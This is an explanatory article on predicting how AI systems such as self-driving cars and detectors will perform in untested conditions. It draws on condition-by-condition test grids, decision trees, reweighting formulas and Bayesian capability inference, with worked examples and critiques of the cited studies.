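# Predicting how an AI system will perform in new conditions from tests across varied environments

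## Why one success rate cannot forecast performance in fog or on bends

Performance forecasting means using an AI system's results in tested conditions to estimate how it will do in untested ones. For example, the developers of a self-driving car may have records of thousands of test journeys, in clear air and in fog, on straight roads and on tight bends, and still need to know whether the car can handle a particular foggy mountain road. They usually report an aggregate score, which is a single average over all the tests, such as the share of journeys the car completed safely. That average is a poor guide to how the car will do on the mountain road, mostly for arithmetic reasons.

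*Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) describes two imaginary cars with similar success rates over many trips. One drives almost perfectly in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. The other copes fairly well in any weather but occasionally crashes, seemingly at random. An operator could run the first car safely by keeping it off winding roads on foggy days, but no such rule would help with the second. Nobody could tell which car they had from a single figure such as the 62.5% of journeys made safely in the paper's illustration.

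### Two cars on one grid

Suppose testers grade fog from 0 (clear) to 3 (dense) and bends from 0 (straight) to 3 (hairpin). Fog and bend are *factors*, measurable features of the environment that testers can vary. A *performance grid* is a table with one factor on each axis, where each cell gives the success rate for one combination of conditions. Car A succeeds when the fog and bend grades add up to 3 or less, and fails otherwise.

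| Car A (invented) | Bend 0 | Bend 1 | Bend 2 | Bend 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog 0 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Fog 1 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Fog 2 | succeeds | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Fog 3 | succeeds | fails | fails | fails |

That is 10 cells out of 16, or 62.5%. Car B succeeds on 62.5% of journeys in every cell. If the testers run the same number of journeys in each cell, the two cars have the same aggregate score.

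Testers can also raise a success rate without changing the system, by adding easy tests. If they add 16 successful journeys on a clear, straight road to a first round of one journey per cell, Car A's score rises from 62.5% to 81%. In a more extreme example from Burnell and colleagues, an agent finds its way to a reward in half of 100 trials. If testers then add 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of the agent, and it passes them all, its success rate rises to 95%.

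A single success rate can also hide large differences in real systems. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) cites a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall. Its error rate was 34.5% for women with darker skin and 0.8% for men with lighter skin.

In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) added fog and darkness by computer to photographs of roads and ran three vehicle-detection programs on them. They scored each program by F1, a measure that combines missed vehicles and false detections and equals 1 when there are neither. In clear weather, the program YOLO11s came first with 0.782, ahead of 0.734 and 0.699. With medium fog and the strongest darkening, it scored 0.643 and was the only one to miss the required 0.65, though narrowly. Over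 all 4,201 combinations of weather and light, YOLO11s met the requirement more often than either rival. A buyer who went by average performance would therefore choose YOLO11s, even though both rivals scored higher in that combination of fog and darkness.

The contents of a cell depend on the kind of test. In a *closed-loop test*, the system's own actions change what it meets next, as when a car drives a simulated lap and a late turn into one bend leaves it badly placed for the following one. In an *open-loop test*, the software responds to a fixed recording, which its responses cannot change. Open-loop tests are cheap and repeatable. Their basic problem, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), is that testers score the software in situations an expert driver got into, but on the road it must handle those that result from its own driving.

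How well open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving depends on the measure. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for eight driving systems on two benchmarks, NAVSIM (open-loop) and Bench2Drive (closed-loop). The two rankings mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. But SafeDrive, which had the best collision score of the eight, ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to over-cautious driving, but the scoring rules behind their closed-loop figures count slowness separately, so the cause is uncertain. An older open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the recorded one, had no significant correlation with closed-loop results across seven systems. These samples are tiny, but a grid of open-loop scores plainly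 doesn't measure the same thing as a grid of completed laps.

### Four ways for conditions to be new

The mountain road can be new to the testers in four ways, and the 16 cells help much more with some than with others.

The mildest change is a new mix of conditions that the testers have already tried. They can predict the success rate without further tests if they estimate how often each cell will come up. They multiply each cell's success rate by its share of journeys and add the results. In a valley where half the journeys meet fog 2 and half meet fog 3, with all four bends equally common, Car A's expected success rate is 37.5%. In a dry summer split evenly between fog 0 and fog 1, it is 87.5%. Car B's is 62.5% in both. Someone who has only the aggregate score cannot do this calculation.

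Forecasting for conditions that lie between tested ones is called *interpolation*, and it can be wrong even within the range that the testers covered. A team short of time might well vary one factor at a time, testing every fog grade on a straight road and every bend in clear air. Car A passes all seven of those cells but fails six of the nine that the team skipped.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a review of how well trained agents cope with new settings, calls this case combinatorial interpolation, meaning that each value has come up before but the combination has not. Its example is an agent that trained with reduced friction or with reduced gravity but never with both. The survey is about the conditions an agent has trained on, while a forecaster works from the conditions testers have measured, but the pattern of seen and unseen combinations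 is the same. The word "interpolation" makes the problem sound a little easier than it is, because fog 3 on bend 3 does not lie on a straight line between any two of the seven tested cells. It is in the opposite corner from clear air and a straight road, and performance there depends on how fog and bends interact.

Forecasting for values beyond the tested range, such as fog 4, is *extrapolation*. On a straight road, Car A succeeded at all four tested fog levels, so anyone looking only at those results would forecast success at fog 4. Anyone who had spotted the diagonal rule would forecast failure, because 4 plus 0 is more than 3. Both forecasts fit all 16 cells, so only a test at fog 4 can show which is right.

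Standard machine-learning tests reveal little about performance in the skipped cell or at fog 4. Researchers commonly set aside a random portion of their data for testing, and that portion contains roughly the same conditions as the rest. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) compared this random split with three stricter splits of image data, in which the test images had unseen combinations of factors, unseen in-between values or values above a cut-off. The models did far worse on all three than on the random split.

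The last possibility, which also counts as extrapolation, is a factor that nobody recorded. This is the worst case because the grid may show no sign of it. Suppose that Car B fails whenever the sun is low and succeeds otherwise, and that the sun was low on 37.5% of the test journeys in each cell. The testers would get the flat grid described above. They would call the failures random, which is correct with respect to fog and bends, but the car would fail on every journey at dusk and on none at noon.

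Lighting plausibly affects performance in practice. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024) reported that the odds of an accident were 5.25 times as high for automated vehicles as for human-driven ones at dawn or dusk, but only 0.335 times as high in rain. These figures describe an older generation of vehicles, and they compare those vehicles with human drivers rather than measuring success rates. Still, a developer who recorded rain but ignored the time of day would have formed far too favorable a view of the vehicles' safety.

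Even accurate success rates for each condition would probably be of little use to a car that cannot tell which condition it is in. In March 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, upgraded its investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, and describes glare and airborne obscurants as badly degrading the cameras. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the system did not detect what was impairing its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. These crashes cannot provide a success rate for driving in glare, because there is no count of the journeys through glare that ended safely.

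### Scoring a forecast

To compare forecasting methods, researchers need to score the forecasts as well as the cars. Most work in this field uses one or more of three measures.

The error rate is the share of yes-or-no forecasts that turn out wrong. If we forecast success in all 16 of Car A's cells, six forecasts are wrong, an error rate of 37.5%. This measure gives the same weight to an unforeseen crash and a needless warning, which is hard to defend in driving, so Li and colleagues report the two kinds of error separately.

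The Brier score is the mean squared error of probability forecasts. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability of success and *y* is the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). A forecast of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 if the car succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, a baseline that *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) also quotes.

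The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would give forecasters no reason to misstate what they believed. He added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster with no skill who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19.

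*Calibration* is agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. If 100 journeys each get a forecast of 80% and 60 of them succeed, the forecasts are 20 points too high. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful, though people often treat it as the mark of a good forecaster. A forecast of 62.5% for every cell of Car A's grid is perfectly calibrated, since 62.5% of the cells are successes, but it is useless for planning a route. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) makes the general point that forecasts can match the observed frequencies and still fail to separate successes from failures.

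The Brier score reflects the difference. *VOLTA* (2026) gives the standard breakdown of the score as uncertainty − resolution + reliability. Uncertainty is the spread in the outcomes, which for Car A is 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.234. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate cases with different success rates. Reliability, despite its name, is the calibration error, so lower is better. The flat 62.5% forecast has no calibration error and no resolution, so it scores 0.234, barely better than always answering 0.5. The diagonal rule also has no calibration error, but its resolution is the full 0.234, so it scores a perfect 0. For Car B, the flat forecast is the best possible from fog and bends alone, and its expected score is 0.234. A poor Brier score can therefore result from a bad forecaster or from a car whose failures depend on something other than fog and bends.

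### Four approaches and what each one assumes

The most direct approach is to forecast from the measured results. Burnell and colleagues did this for agents in a game-like arena, and their forecasts from recorded features were more accurate than those from each agent's own average. This approach assumes that the recorded factors account for most of what decides success. A second approach uses the pattern of passes and failures to infer a capability level, which is the highest *demand* the system can meet on a factor. Demand is how much a condition requires of the system, such as how poor the visibility is. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) uses this approach to forecast performance on new tasks from their demands. It assumes that the modeller has correctly specified how demands and capabilities combine to produce success. Researchers can also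 fit a performance surface, a function that gives expected performance at every combination of conditions, tested or not. Li and colleagues used one to forecast detector scores in untried weather, assuming that similar conditions give similar results. The most cautious approach is to limit every claim to the tested domain. For a self-driving car, this is usually its operational design domain, the conditions in which its designers intend it to operate. This approach assumes that the tests covered that domain properly and that the car stays inside it.

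## Measuring each condition and reusing the results

The simplest way to forecast how a car will handle fog 2 on bend 1 is to look up how it has handled that combination before. Testers record the conditions and outcome of every journey, and anyone who needs a forecast finds the records with matching conditions.

This approach requires no theory of why the car fails, so a forecaster can use Car A's grid without noticing the diagonal rule behind it. Anyone who doubts a forecast can check the journeys it is based on. An odd weakness, such as trouble with gentle bends but not with tight ones, stays in the records, whereas a fitted curve might smooth it away. The records also remain useful when the mix of journeys changes, unlike an overall average. A more elaborate method is worth using only if its benefits outweigh these advantages.

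### From test records to a grid

Burnell and colleagues (2022) set out the approach step by step and tried it on the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition in which software agents moved around a simulated arena in search of rewards. The organizers adapted nearly all the tasks from experiments on animals, and entrants did not see them in advance. Burnell and colleagues used the results of 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tasks, in which the agent only had to reach a reward in the open.

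The first step is to choose the factors. Theory or knowledge of the field suggests that some should affect performance, as fog should affect a car. For the reward tasks, the researchers chose the reward's size, its distance, and whether it was in front of the agent or behind it. They also chose its side (left or right) and its color (green or yellow), which should make no difference. Whether a factor should matter depends on the task. For example, color should affect how a car responds to a traffic light but not how it responds to an obstacle.

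The supposedly irrelevant factors are useful for checking robustness. One agent, Sparklemotion, did much better with rewards on one side of the arena than on the other. Looking only at factors that make the task harder would have missed this weakness.

The researchers then labeled every task by hand and checked how each factor related to success. No factor was strongly correlated with success. The rank correlation was −0.20 for distance, −0.19 for being behind the agent and −0.13 for small size, compared with −0.08 for color and 0.02 for left or right. Distance and being behind the agent were also correlated with each other, at 0.66, which made their effects hard to separate. The researchers kept both, along with size, because in theory all three should matter.

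They drew a grid by dividing each factor into ranges and calculating the success rate for each combination of ranges. They also marked the number of trials in each cell, since a 100% success rate can come from a single trial. The competition had covered the conditions unevenly. Most rewards were at distances of 20 to 35 in the arena's units, and none were at 5 to 10 or 45 to 50.

Sparklemotion and another agent, Juohmaru, had similar overall success rates, but the grids showed different patterns of failure. Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, so it had clear limits, like Car A. Sparklemotion failed all over the grid, much like Car B.

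A grid of basic skills can also help explain failures on harder tests. If an agent cannot reach small, distant rewards in the open, its failure to find one behind a wall is not evidence of a poor memory.

Burnell and colleagues also proposed an overall score, the plain average of the success rates in all cells that contain at least one trial. They call this the agent's capability, though it is a success rate and not a level of difficulty that the agent can reach. Extra tests in an easy cell do not inflate this score. The 16 easy journeys that raised Car A's success rate would have left its average across cells at 62.5%.

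But this score depends on which cells the testers filled. A team that varied only one factor at a time would have seven successful cells and report a capability of 100% for Car A. Burnell and colleagues say that the score requires sufficient coverage. Across the 68 agents, the score had a correlation of 0.96 with the ordinary success rate, so using it instead made little difference for most of them.

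### Forecasting individual trials

A grid shows only two factors, and separate grids for each pair can miss effects that depend on three, such as when rain causes trouble only in fog and heavy traffic. Burnell and colleagues therefore fitted a decision tree to predict the results of individual trials. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to sort trials into groups with similar outcomes.

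For Car A, a small tree might have two questions, whether the fog is 2 or more and whether the bend is 2 or more. If it predicts failure only when both answers are yes, it gets 14 of the 16 cells right. It misses the failures at fog 1 on bend 3 and fog 3 on bend 1, which a few more questions would fix. In practice, a program uses the data to choose the questions. Burnell and colleagues used one called C5.0.

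They set aside 25% of the competition results, fitted the tree to the other 75%, and compared its forecasts with simpler ones. The mean squared error they report is the Brier score.

| Basis of the forecast | Error rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Success every time | 45.3% | 0.453 |
| Average of all agents | 48.0% | 0.248 |
| Each agent's own average | 33.6% | 0.176 |
| Tree with the agent's identity and three relevant factors | 20.6% | 0.154 |
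| Tree with the agent's identity and all factors | 19.7% | 0.148 |

The tree with all the factors mispredicted 19.7% of the trials, compared with 33.6% for forecasts from each agent's own average. With only size, distance and position (in front or behind), the error rate was 20.6%, so the remaining factors added very little.

The error rates probably make the factors look more useful than they were, because the forecasts from averages seem to have been random guesses. For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, this kind of guessing would predict success on a random 70% of trials and be wrong 42% of the time, while always predicting success would be wrong only 30% of the time. Burnell and colleagues mention that some of the forecasts may be random, and their figures are consistent with this. Judging by the Brier score, a forecaster who always predicted each agent's more common result would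 have been wrong about 23% of the time at best. The tree's error rate is still lower than that, but the difference is smaller than the one in the table.

The Brier scores do not have this problem. Knowing which agent was taking the test improved the score from 0.248 to 0.176, and also knowing the conditions improved it to 0.148. Knowing the conditions therefore accounted for less than a third of the total improvement.

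The test was also an easy one, because the held-out results came from the same competition as the rest, with the same agents and the same range of sizes and distances. A harder test would have been to hold out every trial with a small and distant reward, for instance, and predict those results. The study is good evidence that records by condition predict better than averages in familiar conditions, but it provides almost no evidence about new ones.

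The tree also forecasts results for empty cells, but these forecasts are not reused measurements. For an agent called y.yang, it forecast near-certain success in some empty cells and much more doubtful results in others. The researchers suggest testing the doubtful cells.

### Forecasting for a new place

An operator deciding where to run a fleet needs a region's overall success rate more than the result of any one journey. That rate is the sum of the cells' success rates, each weighted by the cell's share of journeys. *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains* (O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues, 2022) turns this calculation into a general formula.

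They work with loss, which is the cost of an outcome. If a success costs 0 and a failure costs 1, the average loss is simply the failure rate. Let *g*(*c*) be the average loss in condition *c*, and let *p*(*c*) be the share of the tests that took place in that condition. The average loss over all the tests is then:

average loss in the tests = sum over all conditions of *p*(*c*) × *g*(*c*)

This is bookkeeping and is true of any set of tests. To forecast for a new place, O'Brien and colleagues keep the measured losses and replace the test shares with *q*(*c*), the share of journeys that will meet each condition there:

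predicted loss in the new place = sum over all conditions of *q*(*c*) × *g*(*c*)

Car A succeeds in all four cells where fog and bends are each 0 or 1, and it fails in all four where each is 2 or 3. Suppose 80% of a region's journeys fall in the easy block and 20% in the hard one. The predicted loss is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which means a success rate of 80%. If the shares are reversed, the predicted success rate is 20%.

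Weather records and maps can often supply the frequencies for the new place, but the frequencies must be for combinations of conditions, not just for each condition separately. Suppose that half of all journeys in a region meet fog of 2 or 3, and half meet bends of 2 or 3. If fog and bends are independent, 25% of journeys meet both, and Car A's predicted success rate is 62.5% (assuming an even spread of journeys inside each block). If all the fog is on the winding mountain roads, 50% of journeys meet both, and the predicted success rate falls to 50%.

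O'Brien and colleagues state that the formula assumes *g*(*c*) stays the same in the new place. For example, a car must handle fog 2 on bend 1 as well there as it did in the test region. If the assumption is false, the forecast is off by the average change in *g*(*c*), weighted by how common each condition is in the new place. Improvements in some conditions can offset deterioration in others, but there is no guarantee that they will.

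Wide bins can break the assumption. Suppose the testers merge fog 2 and 3 into "thick fog" and bends 0 and 1 into "gentle road". Car A succeeds in three of the four original cells, so the merged cell shows 75%. In a region where thick fog always means fog 3 and a gentle road always means bend 1, the predicted success rate is still 75%, but the car fails every time. The prediction is wrong because the mix of conditions inside the cell has changed, even though the car and the effect of fog on it have not. Narrower bins would solve this problem, but they cannot help with a factor that nobody recorded.

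### Finding pedestrians on unfamiliar streets

O'Brien and colleagues tried the formula on Faster R-CNN, an image-recognition program, using Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection of street images from across the continental United States. Each pedestrian the program detected counted as a loss of 0, and each one it missed as a loss of 1. They ignored false alarms because missing a person is more dangerous. This was an open-loop test of one component, so the results are detection rates, not rates of safe driving.

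O'Brien and colleagues had nine candidate factors, including weather, time of day, type of scene, image brightness, the number of pedestrians, and whether the pedestrian was in the road. Burnell and colleagues had chosen their factors from theory, but O'Brien and colleagues chose theirs by calculating mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A factor ranked higher if it was informative about which pedestrians the program missed, and lower if it overlapped with factors already on the list. Image brightness came first, then whether the pedestrian was in the road, then the type of scene. Time of day came fifth, presumably because brightness already provided much of the same information.

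Weather was not in the top six, but fog may still cause the program to fail. Mutual information depends on how often a condition occurs, so a rare condition contributes little even if the program fails every time. For a safety case, it would be wise to add rare but dangerous conditions by hand.

To decide how many factors to keep, the researchers split the test data in half at random 50 times, each time using one half to predict the failure rate in the other. Three factors gave the smallest average error, 0.63 percentage points. The factors were brightness (ten bins), position (in the road or not) and type of scene (three types), which made a grid of 60 cells.

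They measured the loss in each cell on 10,000 images. They then divided another 70,000 images from the same collection into four new "places", covering day and night, each with small or large groups of pedestrians. The program found between 47% and 87% of pedestrians, depending on the place and on whether the pedestrians were in the road. Any single average would have been wrong by at least 20 percentage points in at least one of these cases.

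The forecasts did much better. For pedestrians outside the road, the errors were 0.5 to 2 points according to the paper's introduction, or up to 2.5 according to its results section. For pedestrians in the road, they were 2 to 5 points. The researchers note one worse forecast, for large groups in the road at night, but that category contained only one image.

The forecasts had larger errors for people in the road because the test images contained only 484 of them, compared with 11,169 pedestrians outside the road. Each position had 30 cells, so the average was about 16 pedestrians per cell in the road and 370 outside it, and some cells had none. O'Brien and colleagues counted every untested cell as certain failure, so they underestimated how many pedestrians in the road the program would find. Underestimating is safer than overestimating, but the forecasts were still least accurate for the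 pedestrians at greatest risk.

All four places came from the same collection as the test images, so they differed mainly in their mix of conditions. The researchers also tried two other collections with different cameras, JAAD from North America and Europe and Cityscapes from Germany. The errors on these were mostly around 10 points. The forecasts were too low for JAAD and too high for Cityscapes, so counting untested cells as failures did not guarantee a cautious forecast.

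O'Brien and colleagues had expected some bias because their three factors do not capture a change of camera. The frequencies for JAAD were also partly guesswork, because the team labeled the scene type in only 100 of its 1,031 images and assumed that scene and brightness were independent.

These results are promising for a first look at an unfamiliar city, but an error of 10 points is large for a safety decision. If the program is forecast to find 80% of pedestrians but finds 70%, it misses 30 people in every 100 instead of 20.

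### How quickly the cells multiply

O'Brien and colleagues had good reason to stop at three factors. A grid of *K* factors with *n* grades each has *n* to the power *K* cells. Four grades of fog and four of bends make 16 cells. Adding four grades each of rain, traffic and time of day makes 1,024, and ten such factors make more than a million.

One journey per cell is rarely enough either. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a system that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. With 100 journeys per cell, testing two factors would take 1,600 journeys and testing five would take more than 100,000. Each cell's success rate would still be uncertain by several percentage points either way.

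Forecasts for a whole region are less demanding because they average over many cells, whose random errors partly cancel out. This probably helps explain how O'Brien and colleagues came within a point or two in some cases. The forecasts become less reliable when most journeys in the new region fall into a few cells with little testing. This will often happen in a foggy mountain region, because developers tend to test more where conditions are easier.

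Testers can get more journeys into each cell by using wider bins or fewer factors. But conditions then vary more within each cell, and testers may end up with a figure like Car A's 75% for thick fog on gentle roads. They can also collect more data, though a single team can seldom collect enough to fill a large grid. Several teams might fill one together if they published the test conditions alongside their results.

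### Publishing results condition by condition

Few researchers did so in 2023, when Burnell and colleagues called for a change in practice in an article in *Science*. They cited a survey in which only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results, though those papers dated from 2013 to 2016.

The article has four recommendations:

- Researchers should break results down by the factors that affect performance, and explain how they calculated any averages.
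- Designers of benchmarks, the standard sets of tests that researchers share, should vary those factors systematically and label each test with them.
- Researchers should release every system's result on every test.
- They should also release information about each test, including its labels, so that others can carry out their own analyses.

One of the article's examples is a breast cancer screening system that did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the overall figures might replace its radiologists, even though the case-by-case results give it a reason to keep them.

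Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that labeling tests takes time and expertise, and that splitting results into many small groups can produce patterns by chance. They advise choosing factors in advance where possible and correcting for the number of comparisons. They also recognize that researchers may fear others will find flaws in their systems or publish ahead of them, and propose incentives such as funding conditions and a way to cite other people's results. They add that unlabeled results are still worth releasing, because other researchers with access to the tests can add the labels later.

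By 2026, evaluators had places to store such results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 test items. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) introduce a common format for results and a shared database that covers 22,235 models. Contributors can attach a file with the result of every item, but this is optional, and Batzner and colleagues describe standardized data at that level as rare. According to the OpenEval paper, evaluators routinely discard detailed results once they have calculated the overall score.

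Results are also hard to reuse if the conditions are unclear. Batzner and colleagues cite the language model LLaMA 65B, which has reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same benchmark. The difference came from the software that ran the test. The scores would belong in different cells of a performance grid, and a forecaster who averaged them would get the wrong figure for both setups.

Most published results lack the details that would prevent this kind of mistake. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined about 102,000 reported results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting that another team would need to repeat the test. In 180 cases where developers and outside evaluators had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the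 developers gave none.

Information about failures is scarce too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 110 studies and concluded that benchmarks often reveal little or nothing about how a model makes mistakes. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored papers on five kinds of disclosure, including a count of failures by type and task. The eight papers on benchmarks for AI agents averaged 0.38 out of 1, and four on older kinds of benchmark averaged 0.66. This was a small pilot with a single auditor, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

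These studies are mostly about language models, so they are weak evidence about car developers. None repeats the survey behind the 4% figure, so they cannot establish a trend. They do suggest that the tools for sharing detailed results have improved faster than the habit of using them.

ISED Canada recommends openness by default, but advises evaluators to withhold anything that could help people misuse a system, and to hold back part of their test data so that developers cannot train on it. Where the data are sensitive, it suggests publishing a description instead. A description may be enough for these forecasts, which depend on the conditions and outcome of each test, not its exact content. A developer could keep its test routes secret and still publish how many journeys its car made, and how many it failed, in each combination of fog and bends.

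## Inferring what a system can cope with

No team can test a million combinations of conditions, but it may not need to. If a car fails mainly when conditions exceed its capabilities, ten capability levels might be enough to predict its failures, such as the thickest fog and the tightest bend it can handle. A forecaster who knew these levels could compare them with the demands of any road, including combinations of conditions that nobody had tested.

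Testers cannot observe a capability level directly. When a car leaves the road on a foggy bend, the failure alone does not show whether the fog or the bend caused it. If the same car has driven safely through thicker fog on straight roads, the bend is the more likely cause. John Burden and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a statistical method in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* and tried it on agents in the Animal-AI arena.

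### From demands to a chance of success

The method starts with a *measurement layout*, a diagram that connects the demands of a test to the properties of the system taking it. Testers know the demands in advance, such as a journey's fog and bend grades, but they do not know the system's profile of capabilities, biases and noise. A bias, such as a tendency to steer right, helps in some tests and hurts in others. The noise level allows for results that nothing else in the layout explains. Arrows lead from the demands and the profile, through intermediate steps such as how well the car copes with the journey's fog, to success or failure.

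Each arrow stands for a *linking function*, a formula that turns one quantity into another. Burden and colleagues mostly use an S-shaped curve, the logistic function:

chance of coping = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(capability − demand))

When capability and demand are equal, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to 73% if capability is one grade higher than demand, and falls to 27% if it is one grade lower. Capability therefore has the same units as demand. If testers measure the distance to a reward in meters, an agent with a navigation capability of 20 meters reaches rewards 20 meters away about half the time, and closer ones more often.

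Suppose a car has a visibility capability of 2.0 and a bend capability of 2.5, and it meets a bend with a demand of 3 in fog with a demand of 1. Its chance of coping with the fog is 73%, because its capability is 1 above the demand. Its chance of coping with the bend is 38%, because its capability is 0.5 below the demand. It has to cope with both, so its predicted chance of success is 0.73 × 0.38, or about 28%.

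Multiplying is right when the system needs every capability, since sharp eyesight doesn't help an agent that cannot steer. In other tasks, one capability can make up for another. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that someone can recognize a person by face or by voice, so a blurred image matters less if the sound is clear. For tasks like this, a modeler would add the terms. A plain average of the car's two chances would be about 55%, twice the forecast from multiplying.

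The choice of linking function matters even for the invented Car A, which succeeds whenever its fog and bend grades add up to 3 or less, so a straight road can make up for dense fog. If a modeler treats each capability as a sharp limit and requires the car to be within both, the best such rule forecasts success when fog and bend are both 2 or lower. That rule is wrong in three of the 16 cells. If the modeler instead gives the car a single allowance of 3.5 and subtracts both demands from it, the forecasts are right in all 16. Both versions use the same general method and differ only in the linking function. Burden and colleagues choose theirs from knowledge of the task, which is reasonable for eyesight and steering but much harder for, say, rain and traffic.

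### Working backward from results

To forecast, the modeler uses the layout to calculate a chance of success from the system's profile. The modeler must first infer that profile by working backward from the observed results with Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to profiles that make those results likely.

Two profiles of a car are equally plausible at the start. The first has a visibility capability of 3 and a bend capability of 1, and the second has these figures swapped. The car then fails in fog 2 on bend 2. Its chance of success there was 20% under both profiles, so the failure does not help to decide between them. Next, it succeeds in fog 3 on a straight road. The chance of that was 37% under the first profile and 11% under the second, so the probability of the first profile rises from 50% to 76%. Another success in the same conditions would raise it to 91%.

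The paper's title calls this triangulation. It works only if the tests separate the possible causes. A team that always tested thick fog on tight bends and clear air on straight roads could run thousands of journeys without learning which capability the system lacked.

In practice there are endless candidate profiles, and Burden and colleagues start by treating nearly all levels as equally likely. They use PyMC, a program for Bayesian statistics, to draw 2,000 sample profiles for each agent, drawing more plausible profiles more often. The average of the samples is the estimated profile, and their spread indicates how uncertain the estimate is. Each agent's profile depends only on that agent's results.

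Burden and colleagues advise building a layout by listing the demands of the task, tying each one to something measurable, and giving the system a matching capability. The modeler then considers which capabilities depend on others, whether one can make up for another, and which irrelevant features might still influence the result. If the estimates remain very uncertain, Burden and colleagues conclude that there are too few tests or that the layout lacks an important capability or bias, and they recommend revising the layout and trying again.

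### Forecasts for 68 real agents

Their first experiment used the results of 68 agents from the Animal-AI competition on 69 of its simple reward tasks. The profile had two capabilities, navigation and vision, along with a left-right bias and a noise level. More distant rewards demanded more navigation, and the formula increased this demand by half if the reward started behind the agent. Smaller rewards demanded more vision. The researchers multiplied the chances that the agent's navigation and vision would meet these demands, then mixed the product with a constant that was the same in all conditions. The noise level set the constant's weight, so with a noise level of 0.26, the constant had a 26% weight in the forecast.

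Burden and colleagues held out 20% of the tasks at random, inferred each agent's profile from the rest, and forecast the held-out results. They did this 15 times and averaged the Brier scores. The forecasts were better than those from each agent's own average for agents with success rates between 0.2 and 0.7, about half of the total. They note that these agents' results have variation to explain. If an agent passes 99% of its tests, a forecast of 99% is hard to improve on.

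This is encouraging, but the held-out tasks covered the same distances and sizes as the others. The agents were also less varied than their number suggests. Eleven had the same 26% success rate and nearly identical profiles, so they were probably versions of much the same program.

The profiles are also quite uncertain, as expected with only 69 results, each a success or a failure. Juohmaru, the agent that did well with large, close rewards, had a navigation capability of 2.50 on a scale up to 5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.08. Juohmaru's noise level was 0.26 (standard deviation 0.17), and Sparklemotion, which failed all over the performance grid, had a noise level of 0.31 (standard deviation 0.13), so the noise levels barely distinguish an agent with clear limits from one without. The main difference was in navigation, where Sparklemotion's level was only 0.40. Someone reading only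 the profiles would have thought Sparklemotion was a weak navigator, but its grid suggested more erratic behaviour.

The bias term was more useful. Two agents, Thursday and MadStorks, had similar success rates (30% and 28%), although Thursday navigated better and saw about as well as MadStorks. Burden and colleagues attribute this to Thursday's strong tendency to go right, even when the reward was on the left. A developer could act on that, since correcting a steering bias is a different job from improving navigation.

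The published formula also seems inconsistent with the results. The vision scale runs from 0 to 1.9, so an agent at the very top would have only an 87% chance of coping with the largest reward, yet several agents succeeded on 99% of all the tasks. The paper mentions that linking functions can rescale their inputs, which would fix this by making the curve steeper, so the code may differ from the printed formula. Anyone copying the method should check the slope, because a curve that is too gentle will give predictions too close to 50% for both very good and very bad systems.

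### Thirty agents with hidden profiles

Nobody knew the true capabilities of the competition agents, so the first experiment could test the forecasts but not the explanations. For the second experiment, the researchers split into two teams. Team A invented 30 agents and generated their results from fixed rules, for example "succeeds 95% of the time, or 10% if there is lava". Team B had to work out what each agent was like from its results. The team knew the tests and the general kinds of ability involved, but not the rules.

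The 2,188 tests came from a set of tasks on object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. In one type, a reward drops behind one of three screens and the agent must choose the right ramp to reach it. Agents could fail such a test because they lacked object permanence, or because they forgot where the reward was, fell into lava or could not climb ramps. Many of the tests kept the reward in full view so that Team B could judge these other skills separately. Team B's layout had seven capabilities, one bias and a noise level.

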